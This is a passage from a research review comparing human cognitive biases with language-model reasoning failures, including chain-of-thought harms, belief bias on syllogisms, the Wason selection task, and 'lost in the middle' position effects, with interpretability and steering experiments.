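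Liu and colleagues used an image generator to make 500 problems. In each, a model saw one face and had to find the same person among five candidates who all matched the same description of hair, eyes, age and so on. All six models scored lower with a chain of thought, though for one the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Two scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that every picture showed the same person.

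The adaptation removed the need to remember the first picture, which is the part of the experiment that matters most in people. There was no delay or intervening task, and the picture stayed in the model's context. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* reports that people who have described a face also tend to pick a wrong face rather than say that the right one is absent. The models could not answer that the right one was absent, so the researchers could not look for this characteristic error.

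A further test gives evidence against the human explanation. If the harm comes from faces being hard to put into words, it should shrink when words are enough to tell them apart. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found no such harm for a spoken statement, which is easy to put into words. But when Liu and colleagues used candidate faces with different descriptions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61 to 32% when it thought aloud. This was a larger drop than on the original task, the opposite of what verbal overshadowing predicts. The comparison is imperfect, because this version was supposed to be easier, yet GPT-4o's direct score was no higher.

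Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, traced a similar failure to its source by intervening on it. The questions were about space, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Many of the 15 open models (models that anyone can download) did worse after a short chain of thought. Neutral filler of the same length, set off as a separate turn, left accuracy within 2.3 points of direct answering, and showing the image again after the reasoning recovered less than a point. So neither the amount of text nor forgetting the image explains the drop. (This differs from the pattern-learning problems, where filler did do damage.)

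Zhang then kept a model's own written reasoning, without its conclusion, and swapped the picture for its mirror image. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how far the answer follows the picture, seven models averaged 69.6 when they answered directly and 3.4 with the old reasoning in place, so they were answering from what they had written. In five of six models, correcting the first false sentence in a rationale about overlapping shapes raised accuracy 14 to 35 points above that of direct answers. The harm therefore comes from false sentences, because later tokens follow them, and not from writing itself.

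Zhang likens this to verbal overshadowing. In three models, a simple statistical method could recover the true front-to-back order from the network's internal activity about 90% of the time, even as the model wrote down the wrong order. In people, too, the original memory seems to survive. But the proposed causes differ, and an experiment could tell them apart by testing whether the effect extends to a new face or picture. A detail-oriented way of looking should carry over from describing one face to recognising another, whereas a false sentence about one picture should mislead a model much less about a different one.

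### Labels with exceptions

The third human finding concerns rules that have exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had people sort items such as vehicles into two classes, with feedback after each guess. One feature, such as being built for a cold climate, predicted the class most of the time. Each vehicle also had a different colour, so people could instead memorise the class of each one. Those who had to explain each item's class learned more slowly and made more errors, apparently because explaining made them pay more attention to the rule and less to the exceptions.

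Liu and colleagues gave models lists of ten vehicles, with a licence plate in place of the colour and a rule that held for eight of the ten. A model went through its list up to 15 times, with all its earlier guesses and the feedback in its context. It reasoned before each guess, whereas the people had explained each label after the feedback. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o often had not learned the whole list by the 15th pass, so its average of 12.5 passes probably understates the difficulty.

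The errors are more informative than the averages. GPT-4o was perfect by the second or third pass when it answered directly. With a chain of thought, it did better on the first pass, when it had only a rule to go on, but then stayed at about eight out of ten, the score a model would get by following the rule and ignoring the exceptions. Of the study's results, this one is the closest to the human pattern.

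Of the tasks where reasoning did harm, this is also the one on which the researchers did most to test the cause. When told to focus on the licence plate, GPT-4o learned the list in 11 of 30 runs. When told instead to check first whether it had already seen the same plate, it succeeded in 14 of 15. Given both instructions together, it made no errors on the second pass in any run, just as when it answered directly, so reasoning did no harm once it was about the right feature.

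One variation fits the human account badly. The researchers replaced the plate number with a 0 or a 1 that matched the class perfectly, which created a simple rule with no exceptions. Explaining helps people find broad, simple patterns, so a model with the same tendency should have found this one. GPT-4o learned the list in 1.84 passes on average when it answered directly, but with a chain of thought it failed to learn it within seven passes in 29 of 30 runs. Perhaps it favoured a meaningful feature, such as driving on glaciers, over an arbitrary digit. People might do the same, but the researchers tested this version only on models. The tendency that models share with people may be to favour patterns that make a good story, rather than simple rules in general.

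### Three tasks without consistent harm

In the logic task, people read pairs of statements such as "If it rains, then it is always the case that the grass gets wet" and "It rains, but it is not the case that the grass gets wet". Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) found that people who first explained how both could be true became worse at noticing that the statements contradict each other. Liu and colleagues made problems of this kind from 1,608 pairs of claims, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did much better on them when they reasoned. The proposed explanation is that the human failure depends on ignorance of logic, a condition the models don't meet. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird deliberately recruited people without logical training, whereas the models' training text contains a great deal of logic, which they can use when they have room to write.

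That explanation fits GPT-4o better than it fits Claude 3 Opus, which got worse on all three datasets, or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lost about five points on two of them. Both had presumably read as much logic as GPT-4o. A simpler explanation for why GPT-4o and Llama showed no harm is that they had almost no ability to lose. Explaining impairs an ability that people already have, but these two models scored only 50 to 56% when answering directly, and guessing gives 50%. If the effect depends on not knowing logic, people trained in logic should be immune to it, which would be easy to test.

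In the cup task, people look at two glasses of different shapes, one partly full, and judge how much water the other needs for both to start pouring at the same angle. Schwartz and Black (1999) found that people judge better after imagining the tilt than after reasoning in words. Liu and colleagues turned the task into a multiple-choice question with a picture. Five models scored between 31 and 42%, where guessing gives 25%, and chain of thought made no statistically significant difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that models lack a physical sense of tilting a glass, so reasoning in words doesn't replace a better method.

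This is plausible, but the test was weak. It used only 100 problems, so if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, accuracy would have to change by about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance. The test could have missed a drop as large as GPT-4o's on faces, and one model's accuracy did fall by 8 points. The test also differed from the human experiment in comparing one way of thinking with answering immediately, whereas the human experiment compared two ways of thinking, verbal and imaginative.

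The last task comes from a study by Ap Dijksterhuis (2004). People saw 48 statements about four apartments, each for a few seconds. They then either thought about the choice or worked on an unrelated task, and those who did the unrelated task chose better. Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that people can't hold that many facts in mind, so they choose worse when they deliberate over the few they remember. Models can refer to every statement in their context. When Liu and colleagues gave them 320 statements per choice, they found that reasoning mostly helped, by up to 15 points. Llama 3.1 70B was the exception. Its accuracy fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest version because it often failed to return an answer after deliberating.

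However, the human effect probably doesn't exist. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, failed to reproduce it under the conditions that were supposed to favour it. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, then tried with 399 students, each of whom made one choice after deliberating and one after a word puzzle. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the puzzle, which is not a significant difference. The results were almost 8 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was the effect that its supporters had reported.

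Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 published comparisons. Twelve showed a significant advantage for distraction, four showed one for deliberation, and 45 showed neither. The twelve that favoured distraction came from small studies. Correcting for unpublished results reduced the average effect from 0.15 to 0.02 standard deviations.

So the apartment task fails at the first of the six steps. There is no mismatch between people and models for the working-memory explanation to account for, even though that explanation sounded convincing.

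The explanations for logic and tilting may also be wrong, because nobody has tested them by supplying or removing the supposed dependency. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that adapting the tasks may have removed the effect. They tried some closer imitations of the apartment study, but telling models that they had three minutes to think changed nothing, and a distracting memory task only made the answers noisier. The logic and tilting cases belong in the bottom right of the grid of four outcomes only if the failure was absent because the dependency was missing.

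### Does psychology find more failures than chance?

Chain of thought lowered accuracy on three of the six tasks, but this could have been luck. To check, the researchers used 378 earlier comparisons between direct answers and chain of thought, which Sprague and colleagues had collected across 14 models and many standard benchmarks. The researchers' own study had produced 50 such comparisons, so they drew 50 at random from the 378, calculated the average change in accuracy, and repeated this 100,000 times, a method called bootstrapping. No sample had as large an average drop as their own results, and only 11 contained as many individual drops.

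The odds look overwhelming only if the 50 results are treated as independent, but the results come from six tasks and mostly from the same handful of models. In the published results, 30 of the 50 are drops if slower learning counts as a drop, and 17 of those 30 come from the 18 comparisons on grammars, faces and exceptions. Three of the largest drops are Llama's on the apartment task, where the failures were often missing answers rather than bad choices. Another is the widely quoted 36.3-point drop for o1-preview on grammars. OpenAI's o1-preview always reasons before answering, so the researchers compared its score of 57.7% with the 94.0% that GPT-4o scored by answering the same 440 problems directly. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two models.

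The result supports the modest claim that psychology experiments are a better place to look for failures of chain of thought than a standard collection of AI benchmarks. It doesn't show that the causes of these failures in people also apply to models. Zheng and colleagues found many such failures simply by choosing problems that require inferring a pattern from examples.

### Newer models

All the models in the study date from 2024. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, check their work and abandon bad ideas, which might fix the problem.

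The first evidence from such models was discouraging. Zheng and colleagues tested three of them on three sets of pattern problems. The best, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 26.8%, slightly below the 28.4% that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached by answering directly, and o1-mini averaged 18.7%. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed models short records of games with hidden rules, such as one that moves a chess piece in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models worked out over 90% of the ordinary rules. On one of the unusual chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55 to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models were right less than 25%.

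Jin and colleagues explain this with an equation for the error e in a model's belief after step k of its reasoning:

e_k = (1 − γ_k α_k) e_{k−1} − γ_k ε_k

Here α is how well the step targets the model's remaining error, γ is how far the model moves in response, and ε is random error. If we ignore ε and set γ to 0.5, each step removes 40% of the remaining error when α is 0.8. If the reasoning follows a mistaken idea and α is −0.5, each step adds 25%, and after four steps the error is 2.4 times as large as at the start. This account doesn't depend on anything specific to people, and it would explain why reasoning helps in mathematics, where the next step is usually clear, and hurts when the first guess about a hidden rule is wrong.

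Jin and colleagues also derive a single best length for a chain of reasoning, beyond which the error rises again. This result needs the extra assumption that steps get worse along the way. If the aim, the step size and the noise all stay the same, the average squared error in this equation either keeps falling towards a floor or keeps rising.

These studies again compare different models. Many newer models have a switch for reasoning, which allows a fairer test, and the results are mixed:

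- In *SyntaxBench* (2026), on tasks with strings of letters, Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off when it had one example to go on. For Gemma4-31B the switch made almost no difference on four tasks that it had nearly mastered.
- *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found limited evidence that reasoning makes the Qwen3 models less accurate on most types of question.
- In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped with questions about what people mean and hurt on some others, including questions that invite a naive mistake about physics.
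- *VisRes Bench* (2025) found that reasoning improved every model it tested on visual puzzles.

Even the switch is an imperfect control. *OptimalThinkingBench* suggests that adding a reasoning mode may have made the direct mode worse, which would make reasoning look more helpful than it is. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared separate models and found that those trained to reason did better on four of six benchmarks but worse on LogiQA2, which the paper classes as a pattern-matching task.

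None of these repeats the grammar task, but they point in the same direction as the older results. On problems that require finding a pattern, reasoning still doesn't reliably help and sometimes hurts. The very large performance drops reported in 2024 have no clear equivalent among the newest models that researchers have compared with reasoning on and off.

The change is clearest for images. Zhang also tested six leading commercial models from 2026, and a chain of thought did not make them worse at the spatial questions. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon went back to the picture when it contradicted what they had written. The other three, which Zhang ran with reasoning off, stuck to their text as the open models had. Size alone did not prevent this failure, since an open model with 32 billion weights failed in the same way as the small ones. In a small pilot, Zhang trained one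 open model on examples where the written reasoning stayed the same and the right answer depended on the picture, and the model learned to look again at photographs.

Verbal overshadowing in people depends on a memory that they can't refresh. A witness at a line-up can't go back and check the robber's face as it looked during the robbery. In contrast, the picture stays in a model's context, and the model only has to use it.

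## Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable

Someone checking an argument only has to ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and everything they need is on the page. People find this hard when they already have an opinion about the conclusion. They tend to accept arguments for things they believe and reject arguments for things they don't, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

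*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives two examples of syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. The first is "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk." This argument is valid because its conclusion would have to be true if its premises were, but nobody believes the conclusion. The second is "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." Its conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that mice, which also need water, are flowers.

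In 1983 Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. People also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker. Many later studies found the same bias, so it passes the replication step more easily than most findings in this field. Psychologists still disagree about what the bias consists of. Dube, Rotello and Heit proposed in 2010 that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to answer "valid" but doesn't make their reasoning worse.

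### People and models on three tasks

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) compared people with five language models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new problems so that none could have appeared in the models' training data. Each of the 985 human participants saw at most one problem of each kind.

In the easiest task, people and models chose one of two endings for a comparison such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" The right ending is that seas are smaller than puddles, even though that is unbelievable. Both groups rarely chose wrong, and believability made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

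In the second task, judging syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion. They also made the same main error, accepting arguments with believable conclusions whether or not the arguments were valid. Validity affected the judgments of people and three of the models more when the conclusion was unbelievable. The other two models did not show this difference.

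Among problems of the same type, models also tended to get the same ones wrong as people did. The researchers compared the models' confidence with people's speed. They measured confidence as the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to its two most likely answers. A model that gives 90% to "valid" and 10% to "invalid" has a confidence of 2.2, and one that is split 55 to 45 has 0.2. Models were more confident on the problems that people answered faster, even after the researchers allowed for the type of problem and whether the model was right. The relation was clear for the comparisons and only just significant for the syllogisms.

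This is a useful signature because a model is unlikely to have copied it from written text, which rarely records how long the author hesitated. It doesn't establish a shared mechanism, though, because a confusingly worded problem would slow people down and make a model less certain even if they processed it in different ways.

### The card task

The third task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, is much harder. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards someone must turn over to check the rule that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other.

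- **D:** Turn it over, because any number other than 3 would break the rule.
- **F:** Leave it, because the rule is only about cards with a D.
- **3:** Leave it. A D on the back would fit the rule, and so would any other letter, since other letters may have a 3 too.
- **7:** Turn it over, because a D on the back would break the rule.

Most people choose D and 3. In most experiments fewer than 10% find the right pair, and even academic mathematicians have scored below 50%. People do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. They know to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, though the logic is the same.

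Lampinen and colleagues made everyone choose exactly two cards. There are six possible pairs, so guessing would be right 17% of the time, and people overall did no better. The slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance when the rule was realistic but not when it was arbitrary. The models also did better with realistic rules, although for two of the five the advantage was only marginally significant. Two of the larger models also beat chance on arbitrary rules.

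Realistic content helped both people and models, but they chose different cards when they went wrong. In the example above, people most often picked D and 3, and surprisingly often they picked both letters or both numbers. Models made these errors less often and were more likely than people to pick F together with one of the numbers. This difference suggests that people and models were not going wrong in the same way, though anyone who had looked only at whether realism helps would have reported a shared failure.

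Some of the difference may come from the method. People clicked on one card at a time and could change their minds, while the models had to give both cards at once. The researchers also scored each model answer by how much the question raised its probability, to correct for answers that would be probable even without the question. Without this correction, some models' errors looked more like people's errors.

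Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a more specific pattern. There are two common explanations for why people choose D and 3. Wason thought they were looking for cards that could confirm the rule (confirmation bias). Later psychologists suggested that they simply pick the cards the rule mentions (matching bias). Adding a "not" to the rule separates the two explanations. If the rule is "if a card has a D, then it does *not* have a 3", a person who wants confirmation should choose D and 7. A person who matches words should still choose D and 3, which is now the correct answer. People tend to keep choosing D and 3, so matching explains their behaviour better.

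Abe and colleagues ran this test on nine open models. Gemma 3 27B, which does not reason before answering, behaved as the matching account predicts. With arbitrary rules, it chose the card named in the second half of the rule 70% of the time when that card fitted the rule and 80% of the time when that card could break it. It chose the unnamed card at most 5% of the time. By contrast, when the four reasoning models turned over an unnecessary card under an arbitrary rule, they more often chose one that the rule did not name. The human pattern therefore appears in some models and not in others on the same task, so an investigator has to run the failure check for each model.

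### Copied from people, or learned from the same world?

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied their bias from the many bad arguments people have written. Alternatively, the models and people may both have picked it up because believability is a useful clue in ordinary life.

An example with invented numbers shows why judging an argument by its conclusion might be useful. Suppose that half the arguments someone meets are valid, and that 90% of the valid ones but only 50% of the invalid ones have believable conclusions. A believable conclusion then raises the probability that an argument is valid from 50% to 64%, and an unbelievable one lowers it to 17%. Unless people can check the logic, they will do better by using this clue. Using it looks foolish in psychologists' tests because psychologists deliberately include many arguments for which it gives the wrong answer.

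The two explanations predict different effects from changing the training text. If models copy human mistakes, removing fallacious arguments should remove the bias. If they learn a useful clue, removing them should make little difference, but adding valid arguments with false conclusions, such as logic exercises about walking whales, should reduce the bias. Lampinen and colleagues recommend such experiments but did not run any.

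The existing evidence slightly favours the useful-clue explanation. If models simply copied human mistakes, they should have made the human errors on the card task, but the larger models mostly made fewer of them. This argument is weakened by the fact that text describing the famous mistake also tends to give the right answer next to it. A system should also rely less on the clue as it gets better at logic, whereas copied mistakes might persist. If the useful-clue explanation is right, people and models share a cause, but it lies in the world that both learned from and need not involve any similarity between a brain and a neural network.

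### Everyday situations

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested more ordinary reasoning than judging syllogisms. It used 433 short scenarios, each with a gap and two ways to fill it. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The scenarios covered 11 categories, including changes of state, movements and compass directions. In some, the gap was the outcome of an event, and in others it was the cause. The study tested 46 models and 142 people, who each answered 55 scenarios.

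People answered only 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemma 4 12B, whose answers fitted the human data best, got 61% right. Across the 22 combinations of category and question type, its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. Both did badly on the same surprising kinds of question. For example, if a city is north of Ali and he turns around, the city is still north of him. People got 64% of these questions right, but only 58% when the object was something nearby, such as a painting.

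In a second group of 70 people, the researchers repeated questions that participants had got wrong. Many gave the same wrong answer again and wrote a justification for it, so the errors were not just careless slips.

Studdiford and Lupyan contrast two accounts of this. In the first, a person has an abstract model of the world, in which "north of" works the same way for cities and paintings. In the second, the person matches the whole scene to familiar patterns. A city suggests a map, where north stays put, and a painting suggests a room, where few people think about north. They argue that both people and language models mainly match patterns, and that this suits everyday problems, in which the details usually matter.

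Another set of scenarios differed only in an irrelevant word. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said this about stew in the same situation. Gemma 4 12B's answers also varied with the wording, and their correlation with people's answers was 0.40.

The stew result is probably not a failure of reasoning. People seldom mention a stove for no reason, so a reader may well assume that Ali is about to cook the stew. The participants nearly all gave the same answer, which suggests that they understood the story in the same way. A model trained on human stories would have learned to make the same assumption. The compass errors are better evidence of such a failure, because no sensible reading of the story makes a painting change from north to south when someone turns around.

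The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, the many small units that each carry out one of the attention calculations described earlier. They wrote six variants of each problem. Three changed the relation, for example from north to south, which changed the right answer. The other three changed an irrelevant object, for example from a painting to a mountain. The researchers estimated what would happen if a head's activity on a variant replaced its activity on the original problem, which showed whether the head responded more to the relation or to the object.

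Finally, they switched off the heads most sensitive to objects, which quickly made the model's answers less like people's. Switching off the same number of random heads had a smaller effect, and switching off the heads most sensitive to relations had the smallest. The pattern held when they combined the results of 15 models.

The experiment does intervene on the network, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. Part of the result follows from how the researchers sorted the heads, because a head that responds the same way to paintings and mountains can't explain why people treat them differently. The heads sensitive to objects also tend to come early in the network, where damage affects everything that follows, and removing them lowered the models' accuracy. The researchers drew the random heads from the rest of the network without matching them for position, so they can't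 rule out that general damage is why the models stopped resembling people.

Studdiford and Lupyan also intervened only on models, as they acknowledge, so their inference about people rests on similar answers, which is the many-to-one problem again. The best models' answers were less like people's because these models avoided mistakes that people make. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, both well above people. Studdiford and Lupyan doubt that these models no longer rely on pattern matching, but could not look inside them to check.

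### Changing the bias from inside

Researchers studying syllogisms have intervened on the bias more directly. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) began by giving GPT-2 Medium, a small early model, a very simple problem: "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are…". The model at first favors B, because B followed the same words earlier. One attention head then suppresses the repeated B, and others carry C to the end of the sentence. Kim and colleagues showed that this circuit was necessary to solve the problem, and sufficient without the other heads. When real words replaced the letters, the model still needed the circuit, but other heads that carry everyday knowledge also contributed. So even this small model had learned a procedure that works for any content, though its knowledge of the world still influenced its reasoning.

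Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the mixing in ten larger models with 1,280 syllogisms. They define the content effect as

CE = ½ [(A(valid, believable) − A(valid, unbelievable)) + (A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(invalid, believable))]

where A is accuracy on each kind of syllogism. It is 0 if belief has no influence on the answers and 1 if belief decides them completely. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it got 100% of the valid syllogisms right if their conclusions were believable and 61% if they were not. For invalid ones the figures were 98% with unbelievable conclusions and 67.5% with believable ones. That gives a content effect of 0.35.

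They then averaged the model's internal activity over the arguments it called valid and subtracted the average over those it called invalid. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity, which one can think of as pointing from "invalid" to "valid". They found a second direction, from "false" to "true", by asking the model about single statements. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the two directions scored between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models they examined most closely. Comparisons with two other yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a request was harmless, scored between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap is not just due to a general direction for "yes".

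Adding the "true" direction to the model's activity in some of its later layers often changed its answer about an argument from "invalid" to "valid". Adding the "valid" direction likewise changed its judgements of what was true. Models in which the two directions overlapped more tended to show more bias.

To reduce the bias, the researchers shifted the model's internal activity away from what is typical of judging truth and towards what is typical of judging validity. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%, but its mistakes no longer depended much on whether the conclusion was believable. This resembles Dube and colleagues' view that belief changes people's readiness to say "valid" more than it changes their reasoning.

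Letting the model reason first worked much better, raising its accuracy to 94.6% and lowering the content effect to 0.10. But the two directions overlapped about as much as before. A model can therefore have the overlap and still judge arguments well, so the overlap can't be the whole cause of the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't establish why. They suspect that the overlap comes from training text in which valid arguments usually have true premises, which would fit the useful-clue explanation, but they did not test this.

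Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, found that information about both validity and believability was strongest about three quarters of the way through the network. They tried a similar correction there on eight small models. When the models answered without examples, the correction reduced the bias in six and had no effect on the other two. In Gemma 2 9B, the gap fell from 8.5 to 1.9 points, but accuracy fell from 85.0 to 83.3%. A version that chose the direction of the correction separately for each argument worked on some of the models that the first version had not helped, and raised accuracy by up to 15 points.

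Nobody can do this to a person, so the dependency check has to use something that experimenters can vary in both people and models. The closest option is the chance to work through the problem. Evans and Curtis-Holmes reported in 2005 that people show more belief bias when they have to answer quickly. Models show more when they answer without a chain of thought. Many psychologists explain the human result with two systems, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and logical. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a single network can produce both kinds of answer, so the behaviour alone doesn't show that people have two systems. It also doesn't show that people and models work the same way. A person needs time and a model needs written steps, so the dependency check gives a partial match at best.

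### Reasoning models

The bias on syllogisms has almost disappeared in the best models. Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models. Four of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B, were right at least 99% of the time and scored less than 2 points higher when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted. These models date from 2025, and the leading models are now stronger.

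Most of the apparent bias in some of the weaker models, whose gaps reach 47 points, comes from how Poddar and colleagues built the test. They counted nonsense conclusions, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 syllogisms on which belief and logic "agreed" were invalid, and 58 of the 78 on which they "conflicted" were valid. A program that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a 52-point gap that has nothing to do with belief. Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the 47-point gap, did call most arguments invalid. It also gave the same answer 92% of the time when nonsense words replaced the real ones, which would be unlikely if belief strongly influenced its answers. The measure that Bertolazzi and colleagues use avoids this problem, because a program that always gives the same answer has a content effect of 0.

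Small models still show the bias on better tests. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition to separate logic from content, Qwen 3 4B showed a large content effect until the developers had it translate each argument into symbols for a separate logic program to check. The paper also warns that the competition's measure is noisy enough to penalise accurate systems too heavily. In *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini did worse on implausible syllogisms. Diagrams, which help people with such problems, did not reliably help either model.

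The card task remains harder even for models that reason. Three of the four reasoning models that Abe and colleagues tested got 97.5 to 100% right when the rule was about what someone must do, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if there is blood. They scored 52.5 to 70% on arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, had been almost perfect on syllogisms, but it got 67.5% of the "must" rules right and only 40% of the arbitrary ones. Even 40% is far better than most people do, but someone who had tested the model only on syllogisms would have concluded that content no longer affected its logic.

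## Forgetting the middle of a list and confusing old information with new

Language models, like people, recall some parts of a long list better than others, and they confuse the current version of a fact with earlier ones. They do this even when the whole text is still in their context and they should not need to remember anything. Psychologists have been testing the causes of both failures in people for decades, so an investigator knows fairly well what to look for in a model.

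### The two ends of a list

When people recall a list of words in any order, they remember the last few words best and the middle ones worst. Psychologists call the better recall of early words primacy and the better recall of late words recency. The classic account gives them separate causes. A person can silently repeat the first word, then the first two, and so on, so the early words get the most rehearsal and reach long-term memory. The last few words are still in short-term memory when the test begins.

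Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz tested this in 1966 by trying to change recall of each end of the list separately. Their participants were Army enlisted men, according to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*. One experiment used 20-word lists and varied how quickly the words came and how often they were repeated. Slow presentation leaves more time for rehearsal and generally strengthens primacy. The other experiment used 15-word lists, and some of the men had to do a task with numbers before recalling the words. After 30 seconds of the task, they no longer remembered the last words better than the middle ones, but they still had better recall of the first words, as Save My Exams' *Key Study* describes. A follow-up experiment, *The Primacy Effect in Short Term Memory*, also found that delay affected only the end of the curve, while list length and how meaningful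 the items were affected the start.

The classic account has held up better for the start of the list than for the end. In *A two-process account of long-term serial position effects*, Glenberg had undergraduates study word pairs with a distracting task after each pair. Discouraging rehearsal reduced primacy, as the classic account predicts. But recency persisted after a delay filled with another task, which should have emptied any short-term store. One explanation is that people recall an item well when it is recent compared with its neighbours. Thirty seconds of arithmetic makes the last words of an unbroken list almost as old as the rest, but matters less if the words were already separated by gaps.

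### Position in a transformer

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues asked language models questions about long texts and varied where in the text the answer was. The models did best when the answer was near the beginning or the end, and the curve of accuracy by position looks much like the human one. The effect became known as "lost in the middle", after the title of their paper.

Most language models are transformers, networks built from layers of attention, with a rule called the causal mask that lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a simplified network this rule favours the beginning. Suppose three tokens divide their attention equally among all the tokens they can see. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its content from each. In the second layer, the tokens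 it draws on already contain some of the first token, whose share rises to 61%. After three layers it is 79%. (The proof leaves out the connections that let a token's own content bypass attention in a real network, so the effect there should be weaker.)

Position encoding, which gives the network information about the order of tokens, can pull the other way. In the simplest version that Wu and colleagues analyse, every token of distance lowers an attention score by a fixed amount m. After t + 1 layers, the influence of a token x places back is then roughly proportional to

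C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

where C(t + x, x) is the number of routes by which its content can travel through the layers. The influence peaks at about x = t / (e^m − 1). If m is 0.1, the peak is 19 tokens back when t is 2 and 95 tokens back when t is 10, so a deeper network gives more weight to what came early.

These two forces did not produce a U-shaped curve by themselves. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the right label in a list of eight items, with the answer equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured the start. The U appeared only when the networks had a position encoding and the answers in the training data were always at the start or the end. Wu and colleagues suggest that ordinary writing may have a similar bias, because people put important information where readers will notice it. If so, models would have acquired their curve indirectly, by imitating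 writing shaped by human memory.

However, a model can develop the U-shaped curve without training on human writing. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list did so almost perfectly and tended to begin with the first item, whereas people tend to begin with the last few. Models that had to recall only the last one to seven items did better on items near the end of the list. When trained on both tasks at once, two versions of GPT-2 produced the U-shaped curve, while a larger Llama model recalled nearly everything but began from either end of the list.

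Salvatore and colleagues see this as an adaptation to what the tasks demand. Some psychologists similarly think that people remember recent information better because they are more likely to need it. If so, the shared cause is in the environment, as it may be for belief bias.

Primacy is harder to explain this way, since the whole-list task gave every item equal importance. Salvatore and colleagues link it to attention sinks, which are initial tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the models' primacy and had no significant effect on recall of the last few items. This resembles the human division between the start and end of a list, but the disruption was less selective than discouraging rehearsal, because in the GPT-2 models it also reduced recall throughout the list on the whole-list task. *Mitigate Position Bias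 in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) traced position bias partly to channels of internal activity that rise or fall steadily with a token's position.

The causal mask differs from rehearsal, although both give early items more chances to have an influence. Rehearsal takes time and effort, so a faster list or a distracting task reduces it. A model processes the same list in the same way no matter how slowly a user types it.

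### What a filled delay would be for a model

Waiting, like a rest break, has no effect on a model, so it can't replace a filled delay. *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024) suggests using unrelated text of varying length as a stand-in for elapsed time. An investigator could put a page of arithmetic between a list and the question about it. If the human principle transfers, recency should disappear and primacy should remain. Adding the same amount of arithmetic between the items should then bring recency back.

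The simple position encoding described above suggests a different result. Suppose each token of distance lowers the attention score by 0.01, and the last item is 100 tokens nearer to the question than the first. If their scores are otherwise equal, the last item gets e^1, or about 2.7, times as much attention as the first in a single layer. Adding 1,000 tokens of arithmetic after the list lowers both scores by 10. Both items may lose attention to the arithmetic, but the last still gets 2.7 times as much as the first. Networks with many layers or other encodings may behave differently, so this needs an experiment.

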